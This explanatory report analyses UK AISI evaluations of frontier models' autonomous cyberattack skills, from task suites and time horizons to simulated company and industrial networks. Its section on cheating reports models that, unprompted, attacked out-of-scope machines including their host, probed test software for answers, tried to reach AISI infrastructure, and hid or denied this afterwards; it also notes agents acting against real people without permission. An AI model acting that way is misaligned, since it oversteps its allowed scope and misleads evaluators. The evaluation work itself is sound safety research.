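Mythos Preview's score fell from 73 to 68.6 per cent within weeks, and The Decoder gives no reason for it. The change is probably smaller than it looks. Every percentage in the table is consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts. If that is right, the model succeeded 77 times in the first result and 72 times in the second, and the difference of five could come from a single task. AISI may have rerun the tests, corrected or replaced a task, or disqualified some successes on review. A newer checkpoint is an unlikely explanation, because the one AISI received was stronger and AISI reported on it only afterwards.

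GPT-5.5's score moved by the same five attempts in the other direction, which put it ahead of Mythos Preview. That order is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better model. OpenAI's report gives a margin of error of ±15.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5, and AISI judged the gap between the two models to be within the margin of error. The gap between these two and GPT-5.4 is better evidence of a real improvement, but it is also imprecise because there are so few expert tasks.

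The averages also don't show how much a model gains from trying again. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent of the expert tasks at least once in five attempts, against 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. This measure is more relevant than the average for an attacker who can retry without getting caught.

### From success rates to time horizons

A success rate depends on the mix of tasks, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly everything. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in expert human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It took the method from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how it works for cyber tasks:

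1. AISI gives each task a length, meaning how long a cyber security expert would take to complete it. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. It runs each model on the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It uses the success rates to estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the length of the task.
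4. It finds the length at which that chance is 80 per cent. This length is the model's time horizon.
5. It takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons, which gives a doubling time.

The third step uses a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

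*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *b* is how sharply its success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives a length of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of an hour at 50 per cent reliability has a horizon of only 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

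AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite. The model itself may take much more or less time than the experts. It would also solve some longer tasks, though less reliably, and fail some that a person does quickly.

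### What the doubling times mean

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, though it did not publish this until May. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 16-minute horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | about 2.8 times | about 45 minutes |
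| 4.7 months | about 5.9 times | about 94 minutes |

Over two years the difference is much larger, at 8 times against about 34 times.

The gap between the two figures overstates how much progress sped up between November and February. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published the 8-month figure, called it an upper bound on the doubling time and showed a trend going back to early 2023. The 4.7-month figure starts only in late 2024, with the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The earlier report also relied on experts' estimates of task length, whereas AISI later had timings for over a third of the tasks. The comparison still suggests that progress has been faster since late 2024, but some of the change may come from better data.

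The 4.7-month doubling time does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of about 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, which is some evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to AISI's suite.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trend lines. AISI says it is unclear whether this is a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, supports the view that there was a jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including each of AISI's four difficulty levels, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to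 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a weakness. Epoch AI found it much less clear how far Mythos Preview had improved at discovering weaknesses.

### The effect of the token cap

AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, found that for about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A single attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. A criminal group could easily afford that, so the low cap doesn't reflect a real limit on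 attackers.

The cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore tends to cut models off on tasks that take a person around an hour or more, although the relationship is loose and some models manage much longer tasks within the cap.

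Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. Both are shorter than the February estimate of 4.7 months, presumably because the later calculation gives more weight to the jump in spring 2026.

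Extending the exponential curve a full year ahead would be unwise, because a doubling time of 45 days would multiply the horizon by more than 250 in that time. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Too few long tasks

Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI has few human timings for these six, so misjudging the length of one or two could noticeably shift the estimates for the strongest models.

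The newest models rarely fail these tasks. In the May results, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap and the sixth every time without it. To estimate a horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for a model to start failing, and the suite has hardly any for these two models. AISI said in May that success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate horizons. Its later estimate of 14 hours at 50 million tokens came from a penalised fit, a statistical method that can give a finite answer even when there are almost no failures. That is longer than the longest task AISI listed in May, so the estimate is an extrapolation and much less certain than Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes.

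GPT-5.5 failed 29 per cent of its attempts at expert tasks, even though it could solve all the longest tasks in the suite. If both results cover the same tasks, its failures must have been on problems that take people less than eight hours. A short problem that depends on one obscure insight can be harder for a model than a long but more routine one.

AISI's index of posts lists no new estimate of cyber time horizons between July and late October, although the institute tested several stronger models in that time. In May, it said it was developing harder tests, mainly simulated networks with active defences.

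### Models that cheat

A model can also get the flag without doing the hacking the task was meant to test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that were not part of the task, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat.

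AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the records of each attempt and flag cheating. Every model it tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Share of attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates, since the monitor may have missed some cases. They also count attempts to cheat, whether or not the model got the flag that way. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more.

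In one case AISI had misconfigured a task so that it had no legitimate solution. The model kept trying, and wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage and leaked nothing, but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and sometimes considered there whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

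Successful cheating would make a model look more skilled than it is, while a low token cap has the opposite effect. AISI's staff read the records for all its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This review is a reasonable safeguard, but subtle cheating could still get past both the monitor and the staff. The review also takes time, which is a problem when a developer is about to release a model. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

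The cheating itself matters to operators of real infrastructure. A company that hires a security firm to test its network with an AI agent will give the agent a list of machines it may attack, and AISI's results suggest that the agent may not keep to the list.

### How far open-weight models trail

The narrow suite is also AISI's main evidence on how long open-weight models take to match the skills of closed ones. AISI finds the closed model closest in skill to an open-weight model and counts the months between their release dates. For this comparison, it used the 70-task subset, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

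GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. The upper end comes from its simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI gives that comparison less weight because it is based on far fewer tests. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

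The matches did not change when AISI used the full suite and 50 million tokens per task, so the low token cap doesn't seem to explain the narrow gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag could be slightly shorter.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so actual costs may differ. Even so, at 28 cents a task, an attacker could afford to try the same task against thousands of targets.

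AISI warns that this past lag may not hold for the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If it did hold, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, was the obvious candidate, but CAISI had to estimate its overall cyber skill from ExploitBench alone and gave no score for the narrow suite. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public, but its index of posts lists no results from them up to late October.

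### What an infrastructure operator can learn from the tasks

The scores are most useful for deciding which parts of an attack still require a skilled person. Suppose the website that a water company's engineers use to log in from home has the kind of flaw found in a practitioner-level task. A few years ago, only someone with several years' experience could have exploited it. By 2026 a frontier model could solve such tasks nearly every time in AISI's tests, and the lag between frontier and open-weight models suggests that anyone could download a model with similar skill within months. The company can no longer rely on a shortage of skilled attackers to protect it if it is slow to fix the flaw.

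The doubling times are a reason to review such judgements often. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a risk assessment written a year ago was based on models with about a sixth of the present time horizon.

Every task contains a weakness that somebody put there for the model to find, while a real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw. A score of 70 per cent on expert tasks therefore does not mean a 70 per cent chance of breaking into a well-run company. The tasks are also separate from one another, so they don't test whether a model could get from the water company's login page to the plant.

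The suite provides even less evidence about attacks on the plant itself, because the skills that AISI lists, such as web exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography, are general computing skills. Some would help an attacker study the software on an industrial controller, but none is specific to industrial equipment.

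## How AISI tests attacks on simulated company networks

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine many skills in one attack. A narrow task presents the model with a single weakness. On a range, the model also has to find out which machines exist, decide which are worth attacking, keep track of what it has learned and recover when an approach fails. AISI says work like this takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

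By early December 2026, AISI had published results from two simulated company networks. The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, and its designers built an attack route into it. Zero Energy is better defended and has no built-in route. AISI has also built Cooling Tower, a cyber range that includes industrial equipment.

### How a range test runs

Experts first build a range, a network of simulated computers and services. In AISI's earlier ranges, they also added a chain of weaknesses, so that what the model gained at one step helped it with the next.

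The AI Security Institute explains that the attack normally starts at the point of initial access, when the attacker already has a foothold in the network. In a real attack, the foothold might come from a stolen password or an infected laptop. In the tests, the model is given a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with tools for security testing. The testers therefore don't have to simulate staff who might open a malicious email, but the score doesn't measure how hard it would be to get in.

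The model also gets an objective, which in The Last Ones is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. As on the narrow tasks, a scaffold runs its commands. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from this range, notes that the scaffold condenses the record of long attempts as they go on. Without this step, the record would exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once.

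AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, 40 times the limit it uses to track trends on narrow tasks. An attempt can fail because the model is stuck or because it is too slow to finish within the limit. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, and AISI expected that a higher one would have improved the model's results further.

Testers can score an attempt by how far the model got or only by whether it reached the final objective. They can measure progress on The Last Ones because its designers divided the route into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. Counting steps gives credit for partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never finished the route but completed 16 steps on average. Some steps are much harder than others, so completing half of them does not mean the model was halfway to success.

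Zero Energy has no planned route, so AISI has no list of steps to count and scores a model only on whether it reaches the final objective. A model that almost succeeds therefore gets the same result as one that never leaves its starting machine.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones covers an attack from the first survey of the network to its complete takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model has to exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates.

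Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, The Decoder reported. The table shows how often each model completed all 32 steps.

| Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | First results | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
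| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate accurately. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the first had failed to do, and this is better evidence that it was stronger. GPT-5.5's score changed by only a single run, which is very weak evidence of a real difference.

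As with Kimi K3, the lack of defenders limited what the testers could conclude. AISI said only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The planted route makes the range easier still, because there is always a way forward, and an attacker that knows this will keep looking for it.

AISI's plans for harder ranges included active monitoring, protective software on the machines and defenders who respond in real time. Zero Energy delivered part of that plan.

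### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, calls the Zero Energy range the institute's hardest to date. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It simulates a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, rather than an energy company as its name suggests. The target is the group of Windows computers that the firm's researchers use.

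AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The simulated firm's network has three parts, one each for general business, system management and research. Each is a separate "forest" in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to control who can log in to what. Separate forests are meant to stop an intruder who takes over one part of a company from automatically controlling the others.

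The firm also follows many of the practices that security advisers recommend. Staff use a central login system, and administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes it harder to forge or read. The computers run endpoint protection, which is software that detects and blocks malicious activity.

The NCSC helped review this security architecture, and AISI consulted it on the wider series of harder ranges. This is one of the few publicly known cases where the NCSC contributed to a test itself as well as to the advice that follows from it. Its knowledge of real British networks should make the range more realistic.

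According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, the NCSC found no complete route to the objective. If so, the models succeeded where expert reviewers had found no way through. But the experts reviewed the design, while the models attacked the finished network, in which a router had been set up incorrectly.

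Without a planted route, AISI could not know in advance that the objective was achievable. This made successes much easier to interpret than failures, which on their own would not have shown whether the models were weak or the network was secure.

### Results on Zero Energy

The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to obtain a stored, scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research part of the network, and gave them no hints. An attacker could use this scrambled password to control the Windows computers in that part.

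| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run, the source of the five-hour figure in many headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took roughly three times as long and cost $168, which would still not deter many criminals.

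AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. Twelve runs of the median length would take about 185 hours back to back, but four days have only 96, so AISI must have run some of them in parallel. This makes it easier to fit long tests into a short period of pre-release access.

#### What 12 out of 12 means

A perfect score in 12 runs doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*^12. The lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5 per cent:

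*p*^12 = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

The result is therefore consistent with a true rate of about 74 to 100 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the lower end is about 72 per cent.

That interval accounts for chance variation between runs on Zero Energy but not for differences between networks. AISI tested one network 12 times, and a company with a different layout or different weaknesses might be easier or harder to attack. More runs on the same network would narrow the interval but wouldn't show whether the result applies to other companies.

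#### A large improvement in a few months

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's models went from failing every time on this range to succeeding every time in one generation. AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber progress during 2026, but the models still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. De Zoete said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

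The jump from none to all probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because the range gives no credit for partial progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on tests with more varied difficulty. On challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, and from 17 to 39 per cent at the hard level. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, Elite. These results support AISI's finding of a large improvement, but they also show that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve some challenges and that GPT-6 Astra still often fails on difficult ones.

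How the Astra models worked may matter as much as their scores. They formed hypotheses about how the defences behaved, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When existing tools did not work, the models repaired them or wrote new ones. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A company that relies on blocking familiar attack tools would be less protected against an attacker that can make new ones during the attack.

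AISI also said that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", a threshold for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. So far, the published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models and don't show whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic or Google. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models on the range.

The range has already lost some of its value for comparing models, because a stronger successor could not score higher than 12 out of 12. A successor could still finish sooner or more cheaply. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was almost two thirds shorter than GPT-6 Astra's. But time and cost also depend on the developer's server speed and prices, so they are imperfect measures of skill.

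### What made the test easier or harder

Some of the test conditions that AISI lists as caveats helped the models, some held them back, and some could have done either.

#### The starting position

AISI had intended the models to break through the company's outward-facing machines before reaching anything inside. The misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems from their starting machine, though they still had no login details. AISI called this "assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an attacker had already got in.

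The error made the test easier by removing the outer layer of defence, so the successful runs are evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, but not that they can break in from outside. The Last Ones has the same limitation because it also starts after initial access. The error probably doesn't explain why the Astra models beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

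The router error also complicates the claim that the range had no planted route. Nobody introduced it on purpose, but a careful administrator could have corrected it. Real networks contain such mistakes too, so the result is still relevant to them, but it is weaker evidence about a company that has set everything up correctly. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models starting from both outside and inside it.

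#### Safeguards

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results are higher than an ordinary customer could achieve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections and requires a separate check for people who want to use it for cyber security, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026).

Switching off a model's safeguards doesn't bias the result as a measure of skill. Safeguards also wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker, who might find a jailbreak or remove them from an open-weight model of similar ability.

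#### Windows protection and old updates

AISI also turned off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that isolates sensitive parts of the system, including some login details. The feature did not work well on the range, where simulated computers run inside other simulated computers. Turning it off probably made the test easier, and may have mattered more than usual because the objective was a login credential.

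Only a new test with the feature on could show by how much. The models might fail, or they might find another route after a few more hours.

The computers' software also dated from before September 2026, so it lacked recent security updates. That helps an attacker who knows about flaws that Microsoft or others have since fixed. The effect was probably limited, because the models had no internet access and could not look up flaws made public after their training. Some real companies are further behind on updates than Zero Energy was.

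#### No human defenders

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for signs of an attack. No person or AI system responded to what the models did. This is probably the main way the test was easier than attacking a well-defended company. Defenders who noticed an intruder could disable accounts, disconnect machines or change passwords, which would force the model to redo parts of its attack.

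A median run of 15.4 hours would give defenders time to act. But an attack of that length starting at 6pm on a Friday would finish before 9:30am on Saturday, and many companies have nobody watching their networks during those hours.

The test doesn't measure whether the models could avoid detection. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in his response that the test offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Tests with defenders would have to measure how quickly the model sets off an alarm as well as whether it reaches its objective.

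#### No cloud services

The simulated company keeps all its systems on its own premises. AISI acknowledges that this is unusual, because most organisations now rely on cloud companies to run some of their services and check who is logging in. It is unclear whether this makes the simulated network easier or harder to attack than a typical one. A large cloud provider may have better monitoring and more security staff than its customers, which would make an attack harder. But cloud systems are complicated to set up, and each wrong setting can give an attacker another way in.

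AISI reports that a frontier model found such an opening in the institute's own cloud research platform. A chain of five steps would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. The test differed from an outside attack on a company, but it suggests that moving to the cloud would not necessarily have stopped the Astra models.

#### Differences that may have held the models back

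The network was small and had no real users or old systems. Its size may have helped the models, because there was less to search. The lack of users and old systems probably made their job harder, because real employees reuse passwords and open malicious emails, and old systems often have flaws that nobody can fix any more.

AISI ran every test with the internet off and monitored the models to keep them within the range. It had good reason to be careful, because AI agents in a July 2026 test with open internet access had acted against real people and organisations without permission, as AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed. A real attacker could give a model internet access to look up published research or download tools.

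An attacker could also use a better scaffold, spend more on tokens or have a skilled person guide the model when it got stuck. AISI did not measure what a human and a model could achieve together. For these reasons, it regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. That is reasonable for skill, but the results aren't a minimum for success against real companies, because the tests had no defenders.

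Finally, the models only had to obtain an administrator's credential. A criminal would still need to steal data, demand a ransom or shut something down without being caught, although controlling the administrator's account would make much of that easier.

The NCSC judged overall that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. That seems plausible for a firm without round-the-clock monitoring, but less so for a bank with a large security team. The NCSC helped review the range, so its opinion is well informed but not independent.

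### Why office networks matter to infrastructure

Attacks on ordinary computer systems can be enough to disrupt essential services. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack disabled several online systems at the Department for Work and Pensions, which administers state benefits. Millions of people could not manage their benefits online for days, according to Qubit, citing the Guardian. The government had not named the attacker, and there is no public evidence linking the attack to the Astra models.

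Infrastructure operators are also adding AI to their own systems. In its assessment of AI's effect on the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that this almost certainly gives attackers more targets.

An attacker can also reach a plant through the office network, as in the water company example. Zero Energy tests roughly the middle of that attack, where an intruder who already has some access tries to gain administrator privileges. The Astra models did this without human help, which should worry an operator whose office network is no better protected than Zero Energy's.

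The range is less informative about the next stage, moving from the office to the plant. Operators usually try to block that move with a barrier between the two networks, such as a firewall that allows only a few kinds of connection. Zero Energy's router error weakened a similar barrier, so the models' success doesn't show whether they could have crossed a working one. AISI's planned version, which has stronger isolation and starts the attack from outside, should provide better evidence.

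## How AISI tests attacks on industrial control systems

AISI has published results from only one test that includes industrial equipment, a cyber range called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Like The Last Ones, it has a deliberately planted attack route that starts after the attacker has gained initial access.

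The range has ordinary IT sections as well as industrial ones, and a model solves it by completing the whole chain of steps. AISI's blog posts don't describe the steps or explain what the last one does to the simulated equipment, but they refer readers to a research paper for more detail. AISI's names are a poor guide to what it simulates (Zero Energy isn't an energy company), so the range may not represent the cooling system of a power station or factory, as its name suggests.

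### Results in spring 2026

According to its index of posts, AISI reported in March 2026 that it had tested seven language models on two ranges it had built. These must have been The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, because AISI still had only two ranges in May. None of the seven models completed Cooling Tower.

In April the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview also failed, with the same token limit as on The Last Ones. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck in the IT sections.

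The same checkpoint had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The IT sections of the much shorter Cooling Tower therefore seem to contain at least one obstacle that was harder for this model than anything in The Last Ones.

In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had become the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had already given this checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI did not explain how the later checkpoint got past the sections where the earlier one had stopped.

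### What 3 out of 10 supports

A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with very different success rates. One standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when there are few attempts. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, its two ends are

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The more cautious "exact" method gives 7 to 65 per cent, as it does for GPT-5.5's 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones.

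The model would solve the range about once in nine attempts at the low end and three times in five at the high end. The result rules out a success rate near zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts would be about 1 in 9,000.

Even the low end is worrying if an attacker can keep trying, because a model that succeeds 11 per cent of the time has roughly a two in three chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Each attempt in a simulation starts afresh, but a failed attempt in a real plant could trip an alarm or stop a machine, and staff would then start looking for the cause.

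The change in Cooling Tower results from April to May also isn't enough on its own to show that the later checkpoint was better. AISI's April post doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were ten, and the two checkpoints were equally good, the chance that all three successes would come from the later one would be about 1 in 10. A real improvement is still the more likely explanation, because the later checkpoint also did better in AISI's other tests.

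The overall score also doesn't separate skill with OT from skill with IT. The three successful attempts show that the model could get through the industrial sections. AISI hasn't published where the other seven failed, so the model's success rate on the industrial equipment could be anywhere from 3 in 10, if all seven failed there, to 3 in 3, if all seven failed in the IT sections. A chart of progress by step, like the one AISI published for The Last Ones, would show where the Cooling Tower attempts failed.

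The number of steps in a range doesn't show how hard it is either. The later checkpoint solved The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower, which has seven, in 3 of 10. If the steps within each range were equally hard and independent, the model would have passed each step about 98 per cent of the time on The Last Ones and 84 per cent on Cooling Tower. Each step on Cooling Tower probably involves more work, though with only ten attempts on each range, some of the difference may be luck.

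### A simulated controller and a working plant

Suppose an attacker stops a pump that sends cooling water around a factory. In a simple simulation, a value changes from "on" to "off" and the attack has succeeded. In a real factory, the temperature starts to rise, perhaps slowly, and a backup pump may start automatically. If it doesn't, a separate safety system may shut down the process before anything breaks, or an operator may notice the temperature and open a valve by hand.

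An attacker who wants to cause damage, and not just an interruption, needs to understand computers and also how a change will affect the physical process, including its temperatures, pressures and timing. This knowledge can also help an attacker hide. False sensor readings and interference with controls can evade detection methods that monitor only the network, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025). A realistic simulation therefore has to calculate how the process would respond to each command. It is unclear from AISI's posts whether Cooling Tower does this.

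Safety systems are another obstacle, because engineers design them to act even when the main controls have failed. An attacker might tamper with electronic ones, but others are mechanical, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. A real plant may also have equipment of different ages from many makers, so a method that works on one controller may fail on the next. In its posts, AISI doesn't mention safety systems or the makers of any equipment that Cooling Tower imitates.

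In July, AISI said its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI doesn't mention simulated plant operators, who might notice a strange temperature even if they knew nothing about hacking.

#### A test with real machinery

The American consultancy Booz Allen tested some of these features with real equipment in a study published on 6 October 2026. At its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, it built an isolated imitation of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of IT and OT devices. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the AI models achieved all eight attack objectives, including taking control of a robotic arm and moving it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to acting inside the industrial control zone.

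The table compares the laboratory with what AISI has disclosed about Cooling Tower in its posts.

| Feature | Cooling Tower | Booz Allen's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process | Not stated | Real sensors, a motor and a robotic arm |
| Safety or protective equipment | Not stated | Includes a protective relay, which cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault |
| Equipment from several makers | Not stated | Yes |
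| Defensive tools | None | Firewalls, separate network zones and protective software |
| People who respond | No active defenders | People had to approve risky actions |

Booz Allen gave the models the boundaries of the networks and general direction, but no source code, engineering documents or advanced guidance on operational technology. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that the models had to stop for human approval before exploiting any weakness or causing any physical effect. The attacks were therefore not fully autonomous, although a criminal could easily give the same approvals.

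Firewalls, network separation and protective software delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a setting that required local control prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Despite these protections, the models often found another method or route. A simulation that leaves out settings like the local-control requirement would make an attack look easier than it is.

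Booz Allen sells cyber security services, so it has an interest in showing that the threat is serious. It has not named the two models it used, and InfoCom describes the findings as preliminary. The models achieved all eight objectives, which shows that they could do each one at least once. This isn't a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower.

### An early warning for infrastructure

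Cooling Tower matters to operators because a general-purpose Anthropic model, rather than one built for power stations or water works, completed an attack that included industrial equipment. The first success came only a month after AISI reported in April that the previous checkpoint had failed, so any operator reassured by that result would soon have had to reconsider.

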